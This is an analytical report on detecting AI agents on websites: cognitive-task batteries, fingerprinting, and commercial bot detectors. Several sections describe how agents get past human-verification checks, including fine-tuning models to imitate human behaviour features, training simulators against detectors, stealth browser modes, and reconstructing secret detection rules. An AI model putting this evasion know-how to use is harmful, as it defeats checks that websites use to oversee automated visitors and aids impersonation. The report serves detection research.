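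Rmus and colleagues' own measurements give reason to worry. The table shows how much each agent differed from people on three tasks, measured by the average size of Cohen's *d* across the process features. In information sampling, the participant turns over numbered tiles before judging which of two rows has the higher numbers. In card sorting, the participant has to work out a hidden rule that changes without warning.

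| Agent | Information sampling | Iowa Gambling Task | Card sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.15 | 3.32 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.56 | 1.38 |

Each agent differs most from people on a different task and comes fairly close to them on another. GPT-5's average difference of 0.27 on information sampling is small, since a single feature with that difference would give an AUC of only 0.58. A fourth agent might resemble people on the tasks that give these three away. A stricter check would train the classifier on two agents and test it on the third. All three models date from 2025, so a website today would mostly encounter newer ones.

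### The model or the tool

Part of the gap may come from how the agents took the tests. People watched a moving screen and used a mouse, while the agents received screenshots and replied with structured commands, such as a pair of coordinates.

In the visual memory task, coloured squares appear briefly, and people then click where one of them was. The agent's instructions refer to two images, one with the squares and one without. If the agent can still look at the first image when it answers, the task no longer tests its memory. Tapping to a rhythm is even less comparable between people and agents, because an agent that works from still images cannot hear or see a beat as it happens.

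People and agents also got different instructions. In information sampling, people read that they would lose points for every tile they turned over and that they should keep the loss small. The agents' prompt told them only to find the row with the higher average and didn't mention losing points. Unless the penalty appeared on the screen, an agent that turned over more tiles than people did was following its instructions. In the task about payments now or later, people read that there were no right or wrong answers, while the agents' prompt told them to reason about the trade-off.

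A website can detect agents by a difference that comes from either the model or its tools. If every agent on the web used the same kind of software, a trace left by that software would identify agents as well as a trace left by the model. But the next version of a tool can remove its trace without any change in the model, so where a difference comes from affects how long the test will work. It matters even more for the claim that people and models think differently.

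Rmus and colleagues acknowledge that their human sample was fairly small, with 97 participants from a single recruitment pool. The results do not show how the classifiers would treat people outside that pool, such as much older people or screen reader users.

### An AUC of 0.88 on a real website

If scores again follow bell curves of equal width, a single task with this AUC would perform as follows:

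| Share of people rejected | Share of agents caught |
|---|---|
| 10% | 65% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5% |

Catching 90% of agents would mean rejecting about 35% of people. The study was too small to confirm even these estimates. It included only 97 people, so a threshold set to reject 2% of them would depend on the two least typical participants.

Combining several tasks should work better than using one. Under the same assumptions, four independent tasks with an AUC of 0.88 each would catch 90% of agents while rejecting 2% of people, and eight would be enough to catch the same share while rejecting no more than 1 person in 2,000. Rmus and colleagues found that features from different tasks had generally low correlations, which gives some support to the assumption of independence.

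The random forest did not show this gain, however. Three independent tasks with an AUC of 0.88 each should give about 0.98 when combined, but the forest reached 0.89 with features from three tasks. The comparison is not exact, because the forest also had to recognise several open models and its three tasks may have been weaker than average. Still, a verifier should measure the benefit of combining tasks before relying on it.

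Few people would play a card game and memorise digits to open an email account, and Roundtable accepts that websites cannot put experiments in front of their users. It proposes looking for similar patterns in ordinary typing, clicking and scrolling instead. The battery doesn't show how well that would work, because people logging in to a website don't have to memorise anything or react to losses.

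### Who made the claim

Three of the study's four authors work for Roundtable, which sells human verification to websites: Mayank Agrawal and Mathew Hardy, who founded it, and Milena Rmus. Roundtable's product is called Proof of Human, the name used in Y Combinator's job listing *Member of Technical Staff at Proof of Human*. The fourth author, Thomas Griffiths, is a cognitive scientist at Princeton.

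Roundtable's *Proof of Human verification, powered by research-grade AI* markets the product to survey firms, banks and ticket sellers, and reports that it detects 99% of bots and agents. It doesn't state alongside that figure how many people the product rejects. A test with an AUC of 0.88 can catch 99% of agents if it rejects about three-quarters of people. The product uses different signals from the battery and may be much better, but the published study is not evidence for the 99% figure.

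The company benefits if customers believe that behaviour distinguishes people from agents and will continue to do so as models improve. That is a reason to want outsiders to replicate the study, but not a reason to dismiss the data. The study also included training models to defeat its own test, which a purely promotional study would have avoided.

### Do better models become more human?

Roundtable writes in its summary of the study that models are "empirically not becoming more humanlike". Roundtable's *AI Capability isn't Humanness* predicts that larger models will become less humanlike. If so, process tests would get easier with time.

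The essay's evidence is weaker than the prediction. It cites two studies in which newer or larger models did not necessarily agree more with people, but this does not show that they agreed less. In Rmus and colleagues' data, Qwen, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters, was closer to people than the three commercial agents were, with an average distance of 0.86 compared with 1.07 to 1.65. But these are different models tested at one time, not successive versions of the same model. A weak model may also seem human on some features because it chooses erratically, as people often do.

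The strongest contrary evidence comes from *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 258 published experiments to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Larger and newer models matched people's average answers better. The best model accounted for 59% of the variation in human answers to text questions, while answers from one half of the human participants accounted for about 93% of the variation in the other half's. Among open models, size explained most of the trend. Once *CogGym* controlled for size, newer models were no closer to people on text or images, but they were closer on video.

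This contradicts Roundtable's claim for answers. The question remains open for process, because Wu and colleagues did not analyse response times and left out tasks in which each step depends on the previous one, such as the Iowa Gambling Task.

Binz, Akata and colleagues came closer to measuring how a task is carried out in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). They gave models transcripts of experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability the models assigned to each choice a participant made. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, got better at predicting these choices from one generation to the next. The further training that turns a base model into an assistant made it worse at predicting them, and this effect grew from a Cohen's *d* of 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

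Agents normally run on models that have had this further training, so the result partly supports Roundtable. But a growing loss doesn't prove that the finished assistants are becoming less like people, because the base models they start from are becoming more like them. Predicting a person's next choice is also different from playing like a person. Griffiths is an author of both this study and Wu and colleagues', and Rmus is also an author of this study, so the mixed evidence comes partly from the same researchers.

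Hou and colleagues also found no consistent trend. Larger models generally scored higher on the tasks but were not consistently closer to people. Their Stroop interference was closer to the human level, but in a memory task where participants report whether a letter matches an earlier one, even the largest models reported far too many matches.

These studies suggest that a more capable model doesn't necessarily behave more like a human. They don't support the prediction that the gap will keep widening, and none of them tracked process features across successive generations of the same commercial agent. A verifier using such a test would have to re-evaluate it whenever a new model comes out.

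## What happens when a model is trained to imitate people

Nobody had trained the commercial agents in Rmus and colleagues' battery to play cards like a person, but an adversary could. To use a process feature, a verifier has to express it as a number, such as how often a visitor changes decks after a loss, and compare it with the human average. Anyone who knows the feature and has some human data can therefore train a model to reduce the gap between its number and that average. The impossibility argument relies on this kind of adversary, and Rmus and colleagues spent the second half of their study on it.

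### Copying choices and copying features

Rmus and colleagues began with Centaur, a language model that a team led by Marcel Binz built to predict what people do in psychological experiments. Binz's team took Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on 10.7 million human choices. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the choices come from more than 60,000 participants in 160 experiments, on subjects from risk-taking to moral dilemmas. Centaur takes only text, so Rmus and colleagues limited the comparison to three tasks they could put into words: the Iowa Gambling Task, card sorting and information sampling.

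They also trained five open models themselves, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, in two ways. In action-level fine-tuning, the model receives the record of a person's game so far and learns to predict that person's next choice. Centaur learned the same way, but from many experiments instead of one task. Small errors in single choices can add up, so a model may predict each draw fairly well and still change decks too rarely over a whole game.

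Process-level fine-tuning adds a second goal of matching people's averages on the process features. In the Iowa Gambling Task, the model assigns each deck a probability before each of ten draws. Suppose it gives A 15%, B 10%, C 30% and D 45%, and its last card came from C. It then has a 30% chance of staying with the same deck and a 75% chance of picking one of the two good decks, C and D. Averaging such figures over the game gives the model's features, including how often it changes decks after a loss. The training penalises the model for the distance between each feature and the human average, and large distances count for much more than small ones.

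The table shows the average distance from people across the three tasks. The last column gives the AUC that a single feature with that difference would have.

| Model | Average Cohen's *d* | AUC of one such feature |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, unmodified | 1.65 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5, unmodified | 1.36 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, unmodified | 1.07 | 0.78 |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Action-level fine-tuning (five models) | 0.40 | 0.61 |
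| Process-level fine-tuning (five models) | 0.22 | 0.56 |

Part of the remaining 0.22 is chance, since two random samples from the same population would differ by about 0.1 at these sample sizes. The smallest model came within 0.06 of people, so a verifier could barely use its averages on these features to distinguish it from them. Two groups with equal averages can still differ in spread, but a second measure that also compares the spread fell in much the same way.

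Imitating known features also took little data and computing power. Each model learned from only about half of the 97 participants, and training ran on a single graphics processor.

### Fool rates and the missing human rate

The fool rate is the share of a machine's sessions that a classifier labels human. Rmus and colleagues measured it with random forests trained to separate people from unmodified models, using no sessions from Centaur or a fine-tuned model. They then ran two tests that were harder for the imitating models to pass. One used classifier features that process-level training had not targeted, and the other tested a model on a different task from the one it was trained on.

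| Model | Main features | Held-back features | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-level fine-tuning | 66% | 39% | 20% |
| Action-level fine-tuning | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Centaur | 44% | 43% | not applicable |

Process-level training had a large advantage only on the features it targeted, and it could do harm on others. On held-back features, the model with 7 billion parameters fooled the classifier 22% of the time after process-level training, compared with 48% after action-level training. Centaur, whose training targeted no particular features, did about equally well on both sets of features.

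Roundtable slightly overstates the result in its summary of the study, writing that the gap between people and agents "fully returns" on a new task. The smallest model's distance from people was 0.86 before training and 0.73 on tasks it had not trained on, so a little of what it learned carried over.

A fool rate of 66% means little without knowing how often the same classifier labels real people human, which Rmus and colleagues do not report. If the classifier passes 95% of people, the imitators are still 29 percentage points short, and a verifier can use that difference. If it passes 66% of people, its labels don't help tell people from imitators. If it passes only 50%, the imitators look more human than people do, as GPT-4.5 did in Turing's game.

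A rough estimate of how often people pass can start from the eight unmodified models, which passed as human in about 8% of sessions on average. If people's and machines' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUC of 0.89 that passes 8% of machines will pass only about 62% of people. The uncertainty in the AUC alone widens that to a range of 54% to 72%. On this estimate, the process-level models were already passing about as often as people, and the largest, at 90.5%, passed much more often. The tests with held-back features and different tasks used other classifiers, each with its own unknown human pass rate, so the 39% and the 20% are even harder to judge.

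A website could not use a threshold that rejects nearly four in ten people. Lowering it to reject only 2% of people would raise every model's fool rate. Even the unmodified models would then pass as human about 61% of the time.

### Predicting people and acting like them

*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes the data Centaur generates as often difficult to distinguish from human behaviour, but Centaur's critics argue that it predicts people much better than it acts like them.

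*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. One pays out more often at first, but halfway through the other becomes the better choice. The rule "repeat the last choice" predicts most of a person's moves, because people rarely switch. But a program that plays by this rule can stay on the first machine long after the change.

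Centaur had a similar weakness. When it chose for itself, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. An ordinary Llama model predicted the choices less accurately but came closer to the expected pattern when it played. That pattern came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not from real players. In card sorting, which Centaur was not trained on, it made many more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one. Rmus and colleagues also found Centaur furthest from people on card sorting (0.76) and closest on information sampling (0.15).

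High prediction scores are weak evidence that a model would pass a human-machine test, because a visitor taking the test has to act without a record of a real person's earlier choices.

Other critics doubt that Centaur uses the task description properly. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four experiments with an instruction to always answer "J". A model that followed this instruction would have predicted human choices badly, but Centaur still predicted them better than specialised cognitive models did in all four experiments. In two of them, it did so even when given only the list of past choices. Its predictions were best with the original text, so it makes some use of the description. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* similarly attributes much of its success to patterns in the order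 of people's choices. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that Centaur's answers diverge from people's when small changes in wording greatly alter a question's meaning.

These findings suggest that a verifier could catch such an imitator by changing the instructions of a familiar task. An agent built on a general-purpose model might follow the new instructions well, but it would then lack some of what makes Centaur resemble people. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that Centaur leads toward a model of behaviour without cognition, but this makes no difference to a verifier.

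### When the detector also learns

The classifiers in Rmus and colleagues' study stayed the same while the models improved. In practice, developers can retrain both. The best evidence on what happens then comes from user simulators, which are models that play the human side of a chat so that developers can test their assistants.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on real users' messages and then rewarded it whenever a detector labelled its conversations human. When the detector stayed fixed, the model settled on a narrow range of message and conversation lengths that reliably earned the reward. Training against one fixed detector made its imitation worse: only 11% of its conversations passed as human with at least one of three detectors, compared with 42% for a version that had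 received no reward for sounding human.

Gul and colleagues then retrained the detector at regular intervals during the simulator's training. At least one detector classified the resulting model, UserLM-2.0, as human in 72% of conversations, compared with 100% for real people. Rmus and colleagues' study did not include this human comparison.

| Detector | Average "human" score, UserLM-2.0 | Average "human" score, real people |
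|---|---|---|
| Trained on output from this simulator | 9.4 | 96.4 |
| Trained on output from many simulators | 36.1 | 84.3 |
| Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector | 59.2 | 85.1 |

A detector with examples of this simulator's output could still identify it easily. An earlier version, which had only learned to copy human messages, was harder for the detector to recognise, with an average score of 25.3. One possible reason is that the later training also rewarded the simulator for conveying everything the user wanted. The simulator was also easier to recognise in longer jobs. Its pass rate fell from 95% when the user had one thing to convey to 53% when there were seven.

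This is encouraging for verifiers, but Gul and colleagues knew which conversations came from the simulator. A website does not have such labels and would have to get labeled examples another way, for instance by building its own imitators.

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, also with 8 billion parameters, trained to write replies that human judges would mistake for a real user's. The model earned a reward when a larger language model compared its reply with the real user's and leaned toward the machine's as the human one. The researchers capped the reward because early versions had learned to seem more human than the actual person. The study recruited 360 human judges, who later picked the machine's reply as the real one in 57% of chat pairs and 50% of Reddit pairs.

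Gul and colleagues had poor results when they used language models as judges in training, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' findings, but the two groups measured success differently. Wang and colleagues had people and a language model judge the finished replies, and did not train a new detector on them. Their result shows that training can help a model fool a human reader, but a specialised detector might still detect its replies. They also warn that a model that can imitate a particular person from past messages is well suited to impersonation and fraud.

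### Keeping the test secret

The drop from 66% to 39% on held-back features is the best argument for keeping features secret, since an adversary cannot target a feature without knowing about it. Roundtable similarly writes that the test is robust when the AI does not have full access to the classifier and its features. Zhang and colleagues' study of survey agents is also consistent with this, because only the designer who knew the tests got past them.

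CAPTCHA designers took the opposite view. The P stands for "public", and von Ahn and colleagues wanted the code and data to be openly available as a guarantee of security. A test that depends on hidden features loses its protection if they leak, and Rmus and colleagues have published the features for all 30 of their tasks. A commercial product can use different features and keep them secret, but then outsiders cannot easily check how many people it rejects.

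Each verdict reveals some information about a test, even a well-guarded one, and an operator with many accounts can collect many verdicts. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in lending, where applicants try to work out a bank's secret rule from its decisions. In Germany, for instance, a campaign collected data from volunteers to try to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

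Ghalme and colleagues also show that secrecy can increase a bank's errors, even when the bank has designed its rule to withstand manipulation. Applicants who guess the rule slightly wrong change the wrong things, and the bank can no longer predict how they will behave. It then turns down some good borrowers who would have qualified under a published rule. This result applies only partly to websites, since most people don't adjust their clicking to pass a test. Secrecy probably harms a website less than it harms a bank, but a website's verdicts leak its rule just as a bank's do. Delaying verdicts only slows the leak, because a person who wants to open an account must eventually learn whether it worked.

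### Renewing the tasks

Rmus and colleagues suggest generating new tasks continually, so that an adversary always trains on an old test. The fool rate on different tasks was only 20% after process-level training, which supports this. New tasks also limit the damage from leaks, because what an operator learns about this month's task may be of little use next month.

However, the verifier needs data from people for each new task before it can set a threshold, and if it must reject no more than 1 person in 2,000, it needs thousands of participants. It could collect data from its own visitors, but some of them would be agents. The adversary needs much less data, judging by how few participants the fine-tuned models learned from. And if a program produces the new tasks, an adversary may be able to train on its output, as with puzzles.

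The 20% fool rate also comes from a weak adversary. Each model trained on one task and was tested on another, whereas an adversary facing a regularly renewed test would train on every task released so far. Rmus and colleagues did not train a model on 29 tasks and test it on the thirtieth. The nearest evidence is Centaur, which was trained on 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues found that this training also improved its predictions on experiments it had not seen, by an average Cohen's *d* of 0.28. That improvement is in predicting people, not in acting like them, so Namazova and colleagues' results are a reason for caution here.

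### Copying human behaviour as a whole

Roundtable calls simulating human psychology "exponentially more challenging" than passing a one-time check. No experiment has measured how the difficulty grows, but several show that models are still far from fully imitating people. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the way groups of people had answered questions in 20 datasets. The score, based on total variation distance, is 100 for a perfect match and 0 for a prediction no better than treating every answer as equally likely. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

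That model is now old. Scores rose steadily with model size and had a 0.94 correlation with scores on a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning. If that relationship holds, models will get better at predicting groups of people as they become more capable, even if their behaviour as assistants does not become more human.

*OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether learning to imitate one kind of human behaviour helps a model imitate another. It used 21.4 million interactions from 62 sources, sorted into five kinds: conversation, social skills, reasoning about minds, role-play and judgement. When a small model trained on only one kind was tested on another, it typically had 1.5 to 2.7 times the prediction error of a specialist trained on that second kind. This supports Roundtable, since skill at imitating one kind of behaviour did not carry over well to the others.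 But a model of the same size trained on the whole mixture came close to the specialist on all five. Imitating a wide range of behaviour therefore depended mainly on collecting the data, at least for behaviour that people record as text. In a test outside its training data, a larger model from the same project played users dealing with an AI agent. It scored 93.2 for how realistically it reacted, compared with 93.5 for real users.

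An adversary's model needs to be convincing only in what a verifier can measure during a visit, not in the whole of human psychology. A visit to a sign-up form involves some typing, clicking and scrolling. The verifier doesn't have to decide in advance what to measure, but it can choose only among things that ordinary visitors do anyway.

Keeping the tested features secret and introducing new tasks stops a model that has learned to imitate people only on the old ones, but neither would stop a model that had become human-like in general. A verifier can check for this by training its own imitators on all its past tasks and comparing how often they and real people pass each new one.

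## Traces left by the browser, the network and the pointer

A model that chooses like a person still relies on software to open connections, load pages and deliver clicks, and that software may do these things differently from a person's own browser and mouse. Websites look for such differences by collecting a fingerprint, a set of technical traits of a connection or browser that together identify the software behind it. They can collect one during an ordinary visit, without the special tasks that Rmus and colleagues had to set their participants.

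### What a website can observe

A website can gather evidence from the connection before the page loads. The visitor's internet address shows which network the request came from, such as a home provider, a university or a data centre. To set up encryption, the browser then sends an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods it supports. Firefox's list differs from Chrome's, and both differ from that of a simple download program. A widely used method called JA4 condenses the message into a short code, which a site can compare with the codes of known software.

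The browser also sends headers with each request. These are short lines of text that give details such as the browser's name, version and preferred language. Once the page has loaded, a script on it can read the screen size, installed fonts, number of processor cores and many other traits.

The script can also record events such as key presses, scrolling and pointer movements. A person who clicks a button with a mouse produces a stream of small changes in position, followed by a press and a release.

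Visitors cannot tell how much of this a site checks. *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) measured how many websites use bot detection, but its count is a minimum, because checks of the address or the handshake happen on the server and cannot be seen from outside.

### Pause, think, act

Agents often have a distinctive rhythm, because they wait while the model decides what to do and then carry out several actions quickly. An agent might fill in three boxes within half a second, pause for six seconds, and fill in two more. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) call this a pause-think-act cycle. They expected the gaps between an agent's actions to form two clusters, one below a second and one above.

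Real agents follow the pattern to different degrees. *Whose Agent Are You?* compared six agents with people and ordinary web crawlers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent sent requests in short bursts separated by long pauses, while Google's Gemini agent was slow but steady. AutoGen, an open-source agent, left the longest gaps between events, probably because it calls its model before every action.

Request timing identified some agents more reliably than it identified people. The study measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most visits of a given kind and is usually right when it reports one. With timing alone, F1 was 0.95 for the ChatGPT agent but only 0.54 for people. Choudhary and colleagues also built four measures of the pause-think-act cycle into their detector, but it still caught every agent when they removed all four.

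### Ten decoy websites

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested whether common defences stop agents and whether fingerprints can identify them. They built ten copies of a small website with a clock and a form. One copy had no protection, seven had one defence each, and two combined several. To succeed, a visitor had to submit the form with a code the page had just generated.

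The simplest defence was a robots.txt file, which is only a request for programs to stay away. Others included Google's reCAPTCHA v3, a puzzle from the company Prosopo, and Turnstile, a Cloudflare check that normally runs in the background. Six agents, three tools for scripted bots and three simple download programs made most of the 1,449 visits in early 2026. The table shows how the agents and scripted bots did against three of the defences.

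| Visitor | reCAPTCHA v3 | Turnstile | Prosopo puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| OpenClaw | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Claude for Chrome, with Sonnet 4.5 | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| ChatGPT Agent | Passed | Blocked | Passed |
| BrowserUse | Passed | Passed | Blocked |
| BrowserUse in stealth mode | Blocked | Passed | Blocked |
| Crawl4AI | Passed | Passed | Blocked |
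| Crawl4AI in stealth mode | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Skyvern | Blocked | Passed | Timed out |
| Scripted bots | Passed | Blocked | Blocked |

OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome with the Sonnet 4.5 model also passed every other defence, including both combinations. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer, and Claude for Chrome is an extension in the user's browser. Both therefore visited the sites through an ordinary copy of Chrome and an ordinary connection.

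Fayolle and colleagues counted as blocked 20 visits in which Claude for Chrome declined to solve the Prosopo puzzle, saying that its guidelines did not allow it to get around human-verification checks. The location of the experiment probably helped the tools that ran on the researchers' own machines. Cloudflare's free bot blocker let through even simple download programs that identified themselves, which Fayolle and colleagues attribute to the good reputation of their university's internet addresses. The same programs might do worse from a data centre.

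### Why disguise can backfire

BrowserUse and Crawl4AI each offer a stealth mode meant to make them harder to detect. In these tests, reCAPTCHA v3 let both through in normal mode but blocked both in stealth mode.

A browser reports related facts in several places, and in an ordinary browser they agree. Changing one of them as a disguise can create a combination that no real browser has. Crawl4AI, for example, sent a header naming an older browser version than the one it was running, but a script on the page could still read the true version. Comparing the two gives a site better evidence of a machine than either does alone.

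In stealth mode, 98% of BrowserUse's visits came from IP addresses that a reputation service had flagged as abusive, compared with 2% for its normal cloud version. Fayolle and colleagues could not tell whether the company had done this deliberately or had set up the service incorrectly.

These failures show that the products were poorly made, but they don't show that disguise can never work. An operator whose agent gets blocked has a reason to find and remove the inconsistency. Several tools changed noticeably during the four-month study.

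### Telling the visitors apart

An agent that passed a defence could still be identified. Fayolle and colleagues trained a random forest, the kind of classifier Rmus and colleagues used, to predict whether a visit came from a person or a particular tool. They left out the simple download programs and did not use pointer or typing data.

| Evidence | Share of visits labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Encryption handshake | 45% |
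| Internet address | 60% |
| Address and handshake | 81% |
| Browser traits | 93% |
| All of these | 99.3% |

Agents that ran on their makers' servers were the easiest to identify. The ChatGPT agent had a handshake that no other visitor shared, a fixed screen size of 1280 by 960 and 13 processor cores. The handshake and address were much less useful for identifying agents on the researchers' own computers, because people used the same computers and network.

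The human side of the comparison is weak because it consisted of 40 visits that the researchers made themselves, from two Linux computers. Fayolle and colleagues report nearly perfect results for every type of visitor, but overall accuracy reveals little about the human visits. They made up only about 3% of the visits the classifier had to label, so it could have mislabelled all of them and still scored 97%. Even if it recognised all 40, its actual false rejection rate could still be as high as about 7%. If 1 visitor in 300 is an agent, and a test catches every agent but also flags 7% of people, only about 5% of the visitors it flags will be agents.

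That estimate is also optimistic, because visits from two computers cover little of the variety of browsers, screens and fonts that people use. The classifier may have learned to recognise those two machines. It is also unclear how it separated people from Claude for Chrome, which runs inside a normal browser. It could have detected the agent itself or how the researchers had set up its browser.

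### Detectors that know only people and bots

Many detectors were trained on examples of people and scripted bots, and must classify every visitor as one or the other. To test how such detectors classify an agent, Choudhary and colleagues trained four on recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs and on artificial data that imitated scripted bots. They then ran the detectors on 1,025 sessions in which Claude carried out web tasks through Playwright, a browser-control library that many agents use.

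| Detector | Agent sessions labelled human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network (MLP) | 39.1% |
| Neural network designed for tables of data (SAINT) | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | 0% |

XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It is simpler than the two neural networks but caught every agent. According to Choudhary and colleagues, it relied on coincidental features, such as clicks with no pointer movement before them and missing scroll events.

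XGBoost's training data included no agents, so it had learned these features only to separate people from artificial bots, and they happened to group agents with the bots. This success is brittle because the next agent may not be grouped the same way. A new version of the tool might record scrolling differently, and the detector would then start to pass agents without any warning to the site. People may also show no scrolling, since someone reading a short page may have no reason to scroll.

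The scroll feature may partly be an artifact of how the data were recorded. The people were solving puzzles that required no scrolling, and the dataset lists their variation in scrolling speed as zero but leaves that entry blank for the agents. A classifier can use this difference, although it is not evidence of how people browse.

To fix this, Choudhary and colleagues added "agent" as a third label and trained detectors on examples of it. In 30 training runs with three kinds of classifier, the new detectors missed no agents. It was enough to measure how often the pointer reported its position and how much the length of clicks varied. Playwright, the tool that delivered the agents' clicks, produces few pointer events, and its clicks all last about the same time. The detectors therefore recognised Playwright, not the model's reasoning.

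A perfect result with one model and one tool is limited evidence. Choudhary and colleagues checked that the detectors still worked without typing or scrolling data, which removes the most obvious difference between solving a puzzle and browsing the web. But people may also move the pointer more when solving a puzzle than when reading an article. A fairer test would record people doing the same tasks as the agents.

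The study also shows why a catch rate means little by itself. A classifier that used only the straightness of the pointer's path caught 100% of agents, because it labelled every visitor an agent.

### Which agent, and which model

Some site owners want to admit one company's agent and refuse another's, so several studies have tried to identify which agent is visiting. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where seven agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Each agent made 1,000 visits, and the students used their own computers.

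Browser traits were of limited use when several agents shared them, but typing, scrolling and pointer movement distinguished the agents from people and from one another. Some agents pasted whole answers, while others repeatedly deleted and retyped their text. Some jumped to a button without moving the pointer across the page.

This seems to contradict Fayolle and colleagues, whose classifier was 93% accurate with browser traits alone. But the two groups tested different agents, and several of Fayolle and colleagues' tools ran on servers with unusual, fixed traits. An agent that runs in its user's own browser has that browser's traits, so a site may have to rely on how the agent types and moves the pointer.

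*Whose Agent Are You?* found the same limit in newer agents. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had almost identical handshakes and headers, and a classifier that used either one never correctly identified Gemini. A classifier that used behaviour on the page identified all six agents, as well as people, without error.

That perfect score probably depends on the design of the experiment. The agents were supposed to visit seven pages, but four of them skipped the last one in all 30 of their runs, while the people were told to complete every page. The classifier's data included which pages each visitor had opened, so the classifier could recognise a machine by the missing page. The 30 people also used the researchers' laptop, so their handshakes and headers were far more alike than those of 30 ordinary visitors would be.

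Behavioural evidence takes time to collect. After three requests, the classifier's average F1 across all types of visitor was a little above 0.6, and most of that came from the handshake and headers. A site that must decide whether to send the first page has much weaker evidence than the classifier had for its final scores.

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which model was running an agent. They ran 14 models through the same browser-control software on Wikipedia and Amazon, then trained a classifier on the order, position and timing of their actions. F1 scores for individual models averaged 0.75 and reached 0.96. The classifier relied mainly on timing, especially how long a model waited before its first action and how much its later pauses varied.

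A classifier trained on models using one set of control software did little better than guessing when the same models used different software. Training on both brought the average back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The trace depends on both the model and the software, so an update to either may make a detector's training data out of date.

New models are another difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of the training data and tested whether the classifier could flag it as unfamiliar. It usually did only slightly better than chance. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, but when it was left out, the AUC was below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks. This means the classifier tended to rate it as more familiar than the models it was trained on.

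Their method also assumes that the site already knows the visitor is an agent. They did not test it on people, so the F1 of 0.96 doesn't measure how often it would mistake a person for a model.

### Commercial detectors

Websites mostly buy bot detection rather than build it. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five products that work without showing the visitor a puzzle: reCAPTCHA v3, Turnstile, hCaptcha, FingerprintJS Pro and Roundtable's own Proof of Human. Their detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%.

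Roundtable competes with the companies it graded, and it chose the test's agents and conditions. But university researchers have also found that Cloudflare's products miss many agents. In Fayolle and colleagues' experiment, the only agents Turnstile stopped were the ChatGPT agent and Crawl4AI in one of its stealth modes. Wang and colleagues found that Cloudflare's bot detection recognised one of their seven agents, while their own classifier recognised all seven. Their classifier had trained on the same seven agents, though, and did not have to work for millions of other visitors. A product may also recognise an agent and let it through on purpose, since Cloudflare argues that websites want some bots.

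Google's reCAPTCHA v3 also misses agents. Roundtable's essay *Proof of Human* reported that it failed to detect OpenAI's agent Operator, and in Fayolle and colleagues' experiment it let through most of the agents. Google does not publish which version is running, so a site owner cannot assume that an earlier result still holds. The catch rate also depends on the threshold the tester chose.

Missed agents distort statistics as well as decisions. Fortune (2026) points out that detection systems can count only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature, so published shares of agent traffic are probably too low.

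### The software and the person behind it

A fingerprint is evidence about which software made a request. If a visit's fingerprint matches Claude for Chrome, the site has good reason to think that this extension did the clicking. But the clicks can be the same whether the user approved each step or started the task and walked away. The match also doesn't show whether the user asked for a purchase or the agent misunderstood its instructions.

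A match with an ordinary browser proves even less. The visitor may be a person, or an agent whose traces the site does not recognize. A person may also be copying answers from a chatbot or solving a puzzle for someone else's program. A trait that looks like automation may belong to a person with unusual software.

Control can also pass between a person and an agent during a single visit. Someone might log in to a shop, ask a browser extension to find a pair of shoes, and then take over to pay. The IP address and most of the browser's traits stay the same throughout, and only the typing, scrolling and pointer movements change. A site that labels the whole visit "agent" because of the search would be wrong about who made the payment, and one that checks only the login would miss the agent. The ChatGPT agent signs its requests, which helps a site identify them, but the signature doesn't show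 what the user wanted.

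## People who look like machines, and machines with people behind them

A blind person may use a website through a screen reader, a program that reads the page aloud and lets its user navigate with the keyboard. Pressing a button that way can register as a click with no pointer movement before it, one of the traits that Choudhary and colleagues' most successful detector used to catch agents. A test can also correctly identify a human and still let a machine in, if the machine paid that person to take the test. And when someone sends an agent to buy a ticket, the site's operator may know that an agent did the clicking but not whether to allow it.

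### Blind users and audio puzzles

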